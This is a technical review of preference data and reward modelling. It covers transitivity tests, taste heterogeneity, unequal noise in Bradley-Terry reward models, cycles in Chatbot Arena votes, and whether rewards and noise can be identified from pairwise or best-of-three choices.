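Researchers rarely have repeated answers from the same person, so they often fit models of comparison difficulty to many people's pooled choices, as if one typical person had made them all. Shubatt and Yang do this when they measure how well their model predicts choice rates. Their model captures over 90% of the predictable variation for lotteries and delayed payments, but some of that variation could come from differences between people.

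*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows how easily the two can be confused. In an experiment by Clithero, 31 people choosing between snacks picked KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. Strong transitivity requires the last figure to be above 84%. Moderate transitivity requires only that it be above 58%, so moderate utility fits the data. This pattern could be read as evidence that a chocolate bar is harder to compare with a fruit snack than with other chocolate.

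But the following mix of people would produce the same three figures, even if everyone had a fixed ranking and never made a mistake:

| Share of people | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |

Most people who like chocolate prefer KitKat to M&M's, and so do most people who prefer fruit. The two groups disagree only when choosing between chocolate and fruit, which brings the choice rates for those pairs closer to 50%.

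Si derives a general test for whether differences in taste could explain a set of choice rates. For three options, the condition is

$$1 \le P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) + P(C \text{ over } A) \le 2.$$

The condition holds because a person with a fixed ranking must agree with one or two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". Agreeing with none or all three would make their preferences circular. The average number of agreements across any group of such people must therefore also be between 1 and 2. The condition still holds if each person chooses with some noise, as long as their choices satisfy strong transitivity. For the snacks, the sum is 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81.

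Some patterns fail this condition. Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. The rates for A over B, B over C, and C over A then sum to 2.2. With fixed rankings, anyone who prefers C to A must also prefer B to A or C to B. At most 10% of people hold each of those preferences, so at most 20% could choose C over A, yet 40% do. Weak utility can explain the pattern if A and C are very hard to compare, but moderate utility can't, because A and C are both easy to compare with B.

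The opposite case is a cycle in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Comparison difficulty alone can't explain this, because it can pull a choice rate towards 50% but not past it. The majority choices would still follow a single ranking. Differences in taste can explain the cycle if a third of people rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B.

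| A over B | B over C | A over C | Only the gap matters | Moderate utility | Weak utility | Taste differences alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 85% | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| 84% | 58% | 61% | no | fits | fits | fits |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | no | no | fits | no |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | no | no | no | fits |
| 65% | 65% | 10% | no | no | no | no |

The last pattern requires both differences in taste and comparison difficulty.

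Si also shows that with five or fewer options, differences in taste can explain every pattern that moderate utility can. This includes the rectangles, where the sum is 0.85 + 0.50 + 0.33 = 1.68. Some inmates may have consistently seen tall rectangles as larger, and others wide ones. So if difficulty behaves like a distance, pooled choice rates for so few options can't establish that people found some pairs harder to compare.

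### Testing the taste explanation

Si applied these conditions to two data sets. In Clithero's, 31 people each chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. In Prashnani and colleagues', people judged which of two distorted images looked more like the original, with 40 responses per pair. The table shows the share of option sets whose choice rates violate each condition.

| Data | Options per set | Strong transitivity | Moderate transitivity | Weak transitivity | Taste differences alone |
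|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | 3 | 41.8% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Snacks | 5 | 99.0% | 57.7% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Images | 3 | 29.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Images | 5 | 92.6% | 24.6% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

Differences in taste, or in perception for the images, explain almost all of the results. To check whether the few exceptions in the image data were due to chance, Si looked for violations in half of the responses and tested them on the other half. The test rejected this explanation for one of 22,400 sets of three images and 66 of 174,720 sets of five.

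The other columns probably overstate how badly the transitivity conditions fail, because they use raw choice rates without allowing for sampling error. With 31 people, a choice rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The snack data contain a cycle among M&M's, Fruit Snacks and Reese's, but chance alone could easily have produced it, since each majority is only 18 to 13.

An explanation can also fit well just because it allows almost any pattern of choices. Si calculated the share of all possible choice patterns that each explanation allows. For five options, differences in taste allow 4.8% and weak utility allows 11.7%, so the taste explanation is stricter, yet it fits the data better. Moderate utility is stricter still, at about 0.5%, so its higher violation rates are weaker evidence against it than they appear.

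Even if differences in taste could explain the data, they may not be the cause. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, raises a similar problem with transitivity tests. The null hypothesis is usually that transitivity holds, so a test may find no violations only because there are too few data. Toyoda's null hypothesis is that weak transitivity fails, so rejecting it is evidence that weak transitivity holds. But the simulations of this test used 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, while reward-model training sets usually have at most five votes per pair.

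### Asking the same person again

Repeated judgments can reveal differences in taste without a third option, because they show how much more often annotators agree with themselves than with each other, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues. If $p_i$ is the probability that annotator $i$ chooses A over B, and repeated choices are independent, this difference equals

$$2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i),$$

where the variance is taken across annotators. When a pair splits evenly, two different annotators agree half the time. If everyone is choosing at random, they also repeat their own choices only half the time. If the split comes entirely from fixed tastes, they repeat their choices every time. Two judgments per person are enough to estimate the difference, provided that enough people take part.

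In one such task in Clithero's experiment, participants said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. Of the 31 participants, 26 never changed their answer about either Fruit Snacks or M&M's. A person answering at random would give the same answer all ten times to a single question only about once in 500 attempts. Nine people always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences. These stable, opposed individual preferences are much stronger evidence for differences in taste than the pooled choice rates are.

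Repeated judgments of chatbot responses are rarer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators agreed only weakly about how similar two responses were overall (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When they rated a pair again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one on the five-point scale. This suggests stable differences between annotators, although a one-point margin is generous on such a short scale. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also repeated choices, but no two judged the same pair, so their choices can't be used to identify stable differences between annotators.

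People keep changing their minds both when two options are close and when they are hard to compare, so asking them to repeat a choice doesn't distinguish the two cases. To do that, researchers could adapt Savage's bell example. They could make a slightly better copy of response A, perhaps by correcting one error, and ask the same annotator to compare it several times with the original and with B. Suppose the annotator picks the corrected copy over the original 95% of the time. If A and B are nearly equal and just as easy to compare, the annotator should also pick the corrected copy over B about 95% of the time. If the figure is only 55%, the comparison with B must be harder.

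Researchers would still need to measure the gap between A and B. They could do so by making the slightly favoured response worse in known steps until the annotator begins to favour the other one. If a small change is enough, the responses were close, but if it takes a large one, the gap was large and the annotator had trouble seeing it.

None of these methods can distinguish a consistent mistake from a difference in taste. In the phone-plan experiment, anyone who chose the more expensive plan twice would seem to prefer paying more, and only the known prices show that they were wrong.

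## What does a reward model learn if it assumes equal noise everywhere?

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula infers the size of a reward gap from how often annotators make errors. If it assumes equal noise everywhere, it interprets every even split as a small gap, even when the real cause is noisier judgments. The harm depends on whether the noise varies only from prompt to prompt or also between pairs of responses to the same prompt.

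### Errors reveal the size of a gap

If annotators never made mistakes, they would always choose the better response, whether it was slightly better or far better, so their choices would reveal only the order of the responses. Error rates show how large the gap is, because people make more mistakes when it is small. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a version of this for choices between sequences of actions. Such choices reveal how much better one sequence is than another if they follow the Bradley-Terry noise model, but only which is better if they are error-free. They warn that their results "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise".

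*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives an extreme case, in which one option in every pair is better on every attribute. People who make no errors always choose that option, so their choices don't show how much weight they give each attribute, however many choices are collected. If people sometimes made errors, the error rate would show those weights.

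Suppose one response is 3 points better than another on accuracy and 1 point better on style, and annotators' weights on the two add up to 1. If the weights are equal, the weighted gap is 2 and annotators choose the better response 88% of the time. If the weight on accuracy is 0.9, the gap is 2.8 and they choose it 94% of the time. But if the noise scale is then 1.4 instead of 1, the rate falls back to 88%, and a learner that assumes a noise scale of 1 estimates equal weights for accuracy and style.

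As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, each assumption about the noise also leads to a different training objective.

### Why the errors don't average out

Ignoring unequal noise is fairly harmless in linear regression. If a bathroom scale gives more erratic readings for heavier people, the readings still average out to the right weight. Greene (2010), in *Discrete Choice*, explains that the estimated coefficients remain unbiased, although they are less precise than they could be and their standard errors are wrong. The problem is more serious in logit and probit models, which predict a choice between two outcomes. Greene reports Yatchew and Griliches's result that, with unequal noise, the usual estimates generally fail to approach the true coefficients, however much data there is.

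By contrast, extra noise in choices shifts their average by pulling the choice rate towards 50%, and the choice rate is the model's only evidence about the gap. *Difficult Choices* (Keele and Park, 2006) describes the estimate as the true coefficient divided by the noise scale. This is exact when all the data used to fit the model share one noise scale. If the scale varies within the data, the estimate is a more complicated blend.

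*Estimating Heteroskedastic and Instrumental Variable Models for Binary Outcome Variables in R* (Sarrias, 2023) gives an example with data on the promotion of assistant professors. In separate logit models, the coefficient on the number of published articles is 0.074 for men and 0.034 for women. Universities may give women less credit for their articles, or women's promotions may depend more on factors missing from the data, which would make the noise scale larger for women and shrink all of their coefficients. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, a scale only 1.4 times as large for women would be compatible with every coefficient in the two models.

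If annotators are noisier on medical prompts, a reward model that assumes equal noise everywhere will tend to underestimate how much accuracy matters on those prompts.

### When noise depends only on the prompt

Khorasani and colleagues consider the case where all responses to a prompt $x$ share one noise scale $s(x)$. Suppose a reward model has unlimited labels and is flexible enough to fit each prompt separately. If it assumes a noise scale of 1, it learns the true reward divided by $s(x)$, plus a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect comparisons. Because $s(x)$ is positive, the model still ranks all responses to the same prompt correctly, so the wrong noise scale does no harm if developers use the model only to pick the best of several responses to one prompt.

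They do lose something when they use it for reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward matters. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes the usual objective as an average over prompts:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \Big].$$

The KL term is the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, and its strength $\tau$ is the same for every prompt. For a single prompt, the solution is the one that DPO uses, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes as

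$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\tau\big).$$

If the learned reward is $r/s$, the exponent becomes $r/(s\tau)$, so the language model behaves as if the penalty were $s$ times as strong on that prompt. For example, if two prompts each have one good and one bad response, the fine-tuned model might give both responses equally often. The true reward gap is 1 on both prompts, and $\tau$ is 0.5. If the noise scale is 1 on the first prompt and 4 on the second, the trained model gives the good response 88% of the time on the first and 62% on the second. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same choice rates.

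The shrinkage in this example remains even with unlimited labels, when there is no doubt about which response is better, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain it. Some caution on noisy prompts could be sensible when labels are few, because the gaps there are harder to estimate.

A language model also can't learn a separate policy for every prompt. A new habit, such as giving shorter answers, will help on some prompts and hurt on others, so training has to trade off these effects. The table shows a habit that helps on prompts that are easy to judge and does twice as much harm on an equal number of prompts that are hard to judge.

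| Prompts | Noise scale | Change in true reward | Change in learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to judge | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Hard to judge | 4 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Average | | −0.5 | +0.25 |

If we ignore the penalty for drift, training on the learned reward would favour the habit, even though the reward model correctly ranks the responses to each prompt.

*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) raises a related objection, that the Bradley-Terry model ties the log-odds to the reward gap in the same way for every pair, which may not suit later policy training. Its alternative gives each pair its own scale during reward model training and discards the scales afterwards.

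Even the correct ranking within a prompt depends on the reward model being flexible enough. A reward model must score responses to prompts it has never seen, so it has to generalize from its training prompts. Suppose a point of accuracy is truly worth 2 and a point of style 1. Annotators see differences in accuracy mostly on technical prompts, where the noise scale is 4, and differences in style mostly on casual ones, where it is 1. A model that learns a single weight for each quality will give accuracy a weight of about 0.5 and style a weight of about 1. If one response to a new prompt is a point more accurate and the other is a point more stylish, the model will wrongly score the more stylish one higher.

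This reversal occurs because the amount of noise is related to the kind of difference between the responses. If both kinds of difference were equally common on noisy and quiet prompts, both weights would shrink by about the same factor and the ranking would not change.

### When noise depends on the pair

Even a fully flexible reward model can rank responses wrongly if some pairs of responses to the same prompt are harder to compare than others. Xing analyses this with a model in which the log-odds of choosing A over B are

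$$\ell_{AB} = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,(r_A - r_B).$$

The attention multiplier $\beta_{AB}$ is the inverse of the noise scale and can vary from pair to pair. The default term $\eta_{AB}$ covers anything that favours a response regardless of its merit, such as its position on the screen.

Xing bases the formula on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information. If each unit of information takes effort $\kappa$, the theory implies that the log-odds, given the evidence, equal a default tendency plus the payoff difference divided by $\kappa$. The attention multiplier is then $1/\kappa$, so it is low for comparisons that take a lot of work to check. Xing presents this as motivation for the model, not a full derivation, because the theory's formula applies to a single state of the evidence, while observed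 choice rates average over many states.

Some default terms distort the learned reward in a way that can't be detected from the choices. Suppose the better response has true reward 1, the worse one has true reward 0, and the attention multiplier is 0.5. The worse response also has a familiar format that adds 1 to its log-odds of being chosen. The log-odds of choosing the better response are then 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so people choose it only 38% of the time. If the format adds the same amount in every comparison and the multiplier is the same for all pairs, the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices perfectly by learning to reward the format.

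Unequal attention multipliers do usually leave a trace. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between two scores. Going around a cycle from A to B to C and back to A, the differences cancel:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

Xing shows that the converse also holds. If the comparisons connect all the responses and the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, some set of scores reproduces all the log-odds exactly. In one such set, one response scores zero, and each of the others scores the sum of the log-odds along any path from it to that response. Every path gives the same total because of the cycle condition. Without default terms, a multiplier shared by all pairs satisfies the condition because it only rescales the rewards, but multipliers that differ between pairs generally violate it.

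### How the ranking reverses

Xing's main example has no default terms and three responses with true rewards A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. B and C are easy to compare, but A and C are hard.

| Pair | True gap | Attention multiplier | Log-odds | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10/3 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 8/3 |

In every pair, most people choose the better response. But the log-odds around the cycle sum to 1 + 5 − 1 = 5, so no set of scores can reproduce all three.

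The fitted gaps come from an approximation for choice rates near 50%. Xing scales the multipliers, and therefore the log-odds, by a small number $\varepsilon$. For small log-odds $t$, the choice probability is close to $1/2 + t/4$, so the best Bradley-Terry fit is close to a least-squares fit to the log-odds, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^3$. If annotators compare each pair equally often, least squares spreads the excess of 5 evenly over the cycle. It subtracts 5/3 from the log-odds for A over B and for B over C, and adds 5/3 to those for A over C. The resulting scores, in units of $\varepsilon$, are B = 4/3, A = 2/3 and C = −2. The reward model ranks B first although A is best, and it converges on this ranking as annotators add more labels of the same kind.

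The reversal also occurs at realistic choice rates. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 88% and A over C 60%. When all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 60% for A and 64% for B. B ranks higher because it reliably beats C, while both of A's comparisons are hard.

Moderate utility models rule out this example because its noise scales violate the triangle inequality. The scales are the inverses of the multipliers, so they are 1 for A and B, 0.2 for B and C, and 2 for A and C, which is larger than the other two combined. But the ranking can also reverse when the scales satisfy the inequality. For example, with the same true rewards, B and C could be two drafts by the same writer, with a noise scale of 1 between them, while A takes a very different approach and has a noise scale of 5 against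 either. People then choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 73%. A's average win rate is 57% and B's is 59%, so the Bradley-Terry model again ranks B first.

The result also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. In Xing's example, under the small-gap approximation, A ranks first again if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. If they never compare A with B directly, B's lead grows from 2/3 to 4. Two teams with unlimited labels from the same annotators could therefore train reward models that rank different responses first.

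It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The example needs at least three responses to one prompt, but most prompts in the data that Khorasani and colleagues used have only one pair. A single pair can't form a cycle, and a flexible enough model could fit its choice rate exactly. Cycles can still arise between kinds of response, such as cautious, confident and heavily formatted ones, when a reward model generalises across prompts. Xing's theorem doesn't show how a large neural network would resolve them.

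### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a platform where users ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. The platform's paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), ranks models by Bradley-Terry scores but acknowledges that this assumes a particular form for the win rates.

The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removed ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs from 32 models, or about 200 votes per pair.

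Xing then split the log-odds into a part that a set of scores can reproduce and a leftover cyclic part. Statisticians call this a Hodge decomposition, and *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds a ranking model on the same idea. The log-odds can have a cyclic part even when the majorities don't form a circle, as in the example with A, B and C. The size of the cyclic part is its share of the total squared log-odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes, which is 31% in that example.

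The cyclic share was 4.2% in the Arena votes. Sampling noise alone produces some cyclic part, so Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and simulated 2,000 data sets from it, with the same number of votes per pair. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and 95% were below 3.5%. Under the fitted model, the chance of a share at least as large as the observed one was 0.8%.

The result is fairly robust to the minimum number of votes required per pair, whether 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06), and no longer significant when the data also include pairs with few votes. The evidence comes from the total across all cycles of three models, since no single cycle stands out.

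The departure from the Bradley-Terry model is small. After a rough correction for sampling noise, Xing estimates that using a single score per model loses 0.0013 bits per vote (a fair coin toss carries 1 bit). For two closely matched models, that corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points in the predicted win rate. An error that size could swap two nearly tied models but would rarely reverse a clear preference.

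Xing's theory also predicts a loss of about one eighth of the average squared cyclic log-odds. Before the correction for noise, this gives 0.0038 bits, close to the measured 0.0034. The match supports the approximation but is little evidence about attention, because the formula holds whatever causes the cycles.

### Other explanations for the cycles

Xing acknowledges that the cycles could come from pooling votes across prompts and annotators. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had collected votes from about 90,000 users in 149 languages.

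Pooling prompts can create cycles or make a Bradley-Terry model mispredict win rates, even when the noise scale is 1 everywhere. Suppose three language models are equally good on half of all prompts, and on the other half have true scores of 2, 0 and −2. Over all prompts, the first beats the second 69% of the time, and the second beats the third 69% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those two rates would predict that the first beats the third 83% of the time, but it actually does so 74% of the time. A reward model could avoid this error because it takes the prompt as input, whereas each language model has a single Arena score for all prompts.

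Differences in taste have the same effect if the two halves are users instead of prompts, and one half is indifferent between the models while the other has strong preferences. This is similar to Si's explanation of the snack choices. Random flips at a constant rate also break the cycle condition, because they lower high win rates more than moderate ones. So the test can reject the Bradley-Terry model even when the noise is equal on all inputs.

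Noise may also differ between people. In a separate experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 participants judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and the slopes of their response curves varied sixfold. Differences between people would look like pair-level noise if careful and careless users voted on different pairs of models. Chatbot Arena also chose which models to pair, and Xing's analysis takes that choice as given.

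For a more direct test, researchers could take three responses to one prompt and have the same people judge each pair several times. With enough repeats, they could check the cycle condition separately for each person, so differences in taste and carefulness between people would not affect the result. They would still have to rule out lapses, which can produce cycles within one person's choices. They could do this, for example, by including pairs with an obvious answer.

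## Can the noise level be recovered from the labels alone?

Developers could correct for unequal noise if they knew how noisy each comparison was. The cheapest way to find out would be to let the reward model learn a noise scale along with the rewards, from the labels they already have. The difficulty is that choices depend only on the ratio of the reward gap to the noise scale. If we double every reward and every noise scale, then

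$$\begin{aligned}
P(A \text{ chosen over } B) &= \sigma\!\left(\frac{2r_A - 2r_B}{2s}\right)\\
&= \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{s}\right).
\end{aligned}$$

The factor of 2 cancels, so every choice probability stays the same. Fang and colleagues show that this cancellation also happens in Thurstone's formula, where doubling both standard deviations doubles the denominator.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses a slightly looser definition for rewards, which only requires that one could recover from unlimited labels a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Under this definition, some of the ambiguity between rewards and noise doesn't matter.

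### One factor for everything, or one for each prompt

The ambiguity is harmless if the same factor applies to all prompts. Doubling every reward preserves the preferences and changes only their unit, and developers can offset the change in reinforcement learning by doubling the penalty for drift.

Khorasani and colleagues point out that multiplying the rewards and the noise scale on any one prompt by the same positive factor leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The factor can differ between prompts because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Fang and colleagues describe a single factor shared by all prompts, which understates the problem, because the factor could vary by prompt in their model too.

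This matters whenever training trades off one prompt against another. In the earlier example, a habit helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the other half. The labels show only that it raises a response's log-odds of being chosen by 1 on the first half and lowers them by 0.5 on the second. With a noise scale of 1 on the first half, the habit raises the average reward only if the scale on the second half is below 2, and no number of labels can show whether it is.

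Comparisons of logit coefficients between groups, such as the earlier one of men's and women's promotions, have the same difficulty, and Tutz (2019) notes in *Modelling Heterogeneity* that they are widely considered problematic because of it.

### A separate noise scale for each pair

The labels determine even less if every pair can have its own noise scale. Xing gives a simple recipe for fitting the same labels with different rewards. Let $\ell_{AB}$ be the log-odds that annotators choose A over B. Pick any rewards $v$ that put the more popular response higher in every pair that annotators compared. Then set

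$$s_{AB} = \frac{v_A - v_B}{\ell_{AB}}.$$

The numerator and denominator have the same sign, so the noise scale is positive. Dividing the invented gap by this scale gives $\ell_{AB}$, so the invented rewards fit the labels perfectly. If annotators split evenly on a pair, an infinite noise scale makes any gap fit.

The table applies the recipe to the log-odds from Xing's example of a cycle, using two sets of rewards for A, B and C.

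| Pair | Choice rate | Log-odds | Noise scale if rewards are 2, 1, 0 | Noise scale if rewards are 6, 5, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 99% | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A over C | 73% | 1 | 2 | 6 |

These log-odds violate the cycle condition, so if noise scales are the only complication, the scales can't all be equal. But we can't tell from the labels which comparison is unusual. Under the first set of rewards, B and C are exceptionally easy to compare, while under the second, A and C are exceptionally hard to compare and the reward gap between B and C is five times the gap between A and B.

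Both sets rank A first, because the rewards must agree with the majority on every compared pair. The ranking becomes uncertain when annotators skip a pair. Suppose they choose A over B 88% of the time and C over B 60% of the time, but never compare A with C. If both pairs are equally noisy, A is the best response. But C is the best if the rewards are 0 for B, 2 for A and 4 for C, and these rewards produce the same choice rates when the noise scale is 1 between A and B and 10 between B and C. Moderate utility doesn't rule this out, because a noise scale of 10 between A and C would satisfy the triangle inequality.

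If annotators also have default tendencies, such as favouring a familiar format, then any rewards at all can fit. Xing's recipe is to choose the rewards and the attention multipliers $\beta$ freely and let the default term make up the difference:

$$\eta_{AB} = \ell_{AB} - \beta_{AB}(v_A - v_B).$$

A response that wins 88% of the time could be a point worse than its rival if the multiplier is 1 and its format adds 3 to its log-odds. Developers can remove the effect of screen position by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds, but this doesn't remove the effects of format or length, which are part of the response.

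### What more labels can determine

Asking more people about the same pair gives a more precise estimate of its choice rate. With 10,000 labels and a choice rate of 73%, the standard error is less than half a percentage point, so the log-odds must be close to 1. But the reward gap could still be 1 with a noise scale of 1, or 4 with a noise scale of 4.

Xing expresses this with Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of the labels responds to small changes in the unknowns. If the gap $\Delta$ and the multiplier $\beta$ are both unknown, the information in one label forms a two-by-two matrix. Up to a common factor, the entry for the gap is $\beta^2$, the entry for the multiplier is $\Delta^2$, and the two entries that link them are both $\beta\Delta$. The determinant is therefore proportional to

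$$\beta^2 \cdot \Delta^2 - (\beta\Delta)^2 = 0.$$

A determinant of zero means that some combination of small changes has no effect on the labels. Here, that combination is raising the gap by a tiny percentage and lowering the multiplier by the same percentage. Collecting $n$ labels on the pair multiplies the matrix by $n$, and the determinant remains zero.

A Bayesian prior, which assigns each explanation a probability before any labels are collected, doesn't solve the problem either. If every possible label has the same probability under one explanation as under the other, collecting more labels never changes the prior odds between them.

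Without default terms or differences in taste, repeated labels show which response is better, since people choose it more than half the time, but this can take many labels. With a gap of 1 and a noise scale of 4, people choose the better response 56% of the time, and it takes about 170 voters for the majority to have a 95% chance of being right. Having the same people judge the pair repeatedly can also separate stable differences between people from random error, but each person's choice rate still depends only on the ratio of gap to noise.

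### What assumptions can determine

In 1927, Thurstone compared the number of unknowns with the number of equations. Each pair of options gives one choice rate, and so one equation. One option's value can serve as the zero point and its standard deviation as the unit, which leaves $2n-2$ unknown values and standard deviations for $n$ options. If every pair can also have its own correlation between the two judgments, each pair adds an unknown as well as an equation, and Thurstone called the problem "insoluble". If all pairs share one correlation, five options are enough, because they give ten equations for nine unknowns. If the correlation is zero, four options give six equations for six unknowns. Burros and Gibson (1954) later developed a solution for the zero-correlation case that doesn't require the standard deviations to be roughly equal.

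Even with enough equations, the labels may not determine the noise level. If all the options are equally good, every choice rate is 50% whatever the standard deviations are. In other cases, several solutions may fit the same choice rates. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, notes that pairwise data do not uniquely identify Thurstone's simplified cases. Noise affects the choices only through the difference between two judgments, and different kinds of noise can give that difference the same variance. For instance, the variance is 2 for two independent judgments with variance 1, and also for two judgments with variance 2 and a correlation of one half.

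Most preference data sets have far fewer than four responses per prompt. A prompt with two responses gives only one equation, so developers have to pool prompts and assume that reward and noise depend on the text in some regular way. The standard model that Sarrias describes for yes-or-no outcomes does this by letting the noise depend on specific known variables.

Such assumptions can make both rewards and noise identifiable. Suppose a response's reward is a weighted sum of its accuracy and style, with the same weights on every prompt. Annotators will split evenly when an advantage in accuracy offsets an advantage in style, however noisy their judgments are. If one point of accuracy offsets two points of style, accuracy has twice the weight. The weights then give the reward gap for every other pair, up to a common factor. Dividing each gap by the pair's log-odds gives the pair's noise scale,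 up to the same factor.

Khan (2013), in *Distribution free estimation of heteroskedastic binary response models using Probit/Logit criterion functions*, uses a related result to estimate the weights. A logit or probit model whose noise scale can be any function of the inputs is equivalent to a model that fixes only the median of the error. Such a model requires only that people choose the better option more than half the time. The exact shape of the logistic curve no longer helps to determine the rewards, so recovering them depends on the assumed form of the reward.

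The estimated noise can be wrong if the reward has a different form from the one assumed. Suppose annotators prefer a response with one correct fact to a response with none 88% of the time, but prefer eleven facts to ten only 62% of the time. The log-odds are about 2 and 0.5. If every fact is worth the same, the noise scale must be four times as large for the longer responses, perhaps because they are harder to check. If the noise scale is the same for both comparisons, the eleventh fact must be worth a quarter as much as the first, perhaps because the reader has already learned enough. Both explanations are plausible and fit the labels equally well.

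### Choosing the best of three

Choices among three responses provide information that pairwise choices don't. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study the correlated probit model in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. In this model, the values a person places on $n$ responses follow a joint normal distribution. Each response has a mean and a variance, and each pair has a covariance, so the model can represent a tendency for people who like one response to also like another.

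Pairwise choices provably can't determine the means and covariances of three or more responses, even after fixing the zero point and the unit. For any set of means and covariances, infinitely many others give the same pairwise choice rates. By a count like Thurstone's, there are $n-2$ more unknowns than pairs. If the means all differ, one can change them slightly and adjust the variances and covariances so that every pair keeps the same ratio of mean gap to noise.

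When all the means are equal, people split evenly on every pair, whatever the covariances are, but their choices among three responses still depend on the covariances. Suppose people's judgments of A, B and C are independent. If all three have the same standard deviation, people pick each one as the best a third of the time. If C's standard deviation is three times as large as the others', people pick C 43% of the time and A and B 29% each. They pick C more often because they often see it as either better than both of the others or worse than both.

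Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three choices, combined with pairwise choices, are enough to recover all the means and covariances. The first step is to work out how often people rank three responses in each order:

$$P(A > B > C) = P(B > C) - P(B \text{ is best of the three}).$$

B beats C in three of the six possible orders, and B comes first in two of those three. Subtracting the frequency with which B comes first from the frequency with which B beats C therefore gives the frequency of the order A, B, C. The pairwise rates give the ratio of gap to noise for each pair, and the frequencies of the orders show how the differences between responses vary together. For more than three responses, the proof combines overlapping groups of three. When two groups share a pair, the noise for that pair must be the same in both, which puts the groups on the same scale.

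Pairwise choices are still necessary with only three responses, because best-of-three choices alone give two independent rates for four unknowns. If each person ranks all three responses, the rankings contain all the data required for the proof, but splitting them into separate pairwise labels loses the information about covariances.

The number of rankings required grows roughly with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of responses and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error in any mean or covariance. Halving the error or doubling the number of responses therefore takes about four times as many rankings. A lower bound with the same dependence on $n$ and $\varepsilon$ shows that no method can improve much on this scaling. The guarantee also includes a factor of $1/\gamma^{24}$, where $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how often people give each possible ordering of any three responses.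 Reducing $\gamma$ from 10% to 5% multiplies the guaranteed number of rankings by about 17 million. This factor comes from the proof's upper bound, so the number needed in practice may be far lower.

In simulations where all the means were zero and the covariances were random, a correlated probit model predicted people's choices between two options from their rankings of four others. It was right 51% of the time when trained on pairwise choices and 67% of the time when trained on best-of-three choices. The pairwise version also found correlations where none existed, and its results could depend on the starting values used in training.

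The benefit was much smaller on real data about films, jokes and sushi. In all 16 tests, the pairwise probit model was 1 to 5 percentage points less accurate than a simpler logit model without correlations. The best-of-three version matched the logit model in 14 tests, was 2 points more accurate in one and 1 point less accurate in the other. Adding parameters that the pairwise data couldn't determine had made predictions worse, and the best-of-three data mostly just removed that disadvantage. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gain over the logit model to large differences in average popularity.

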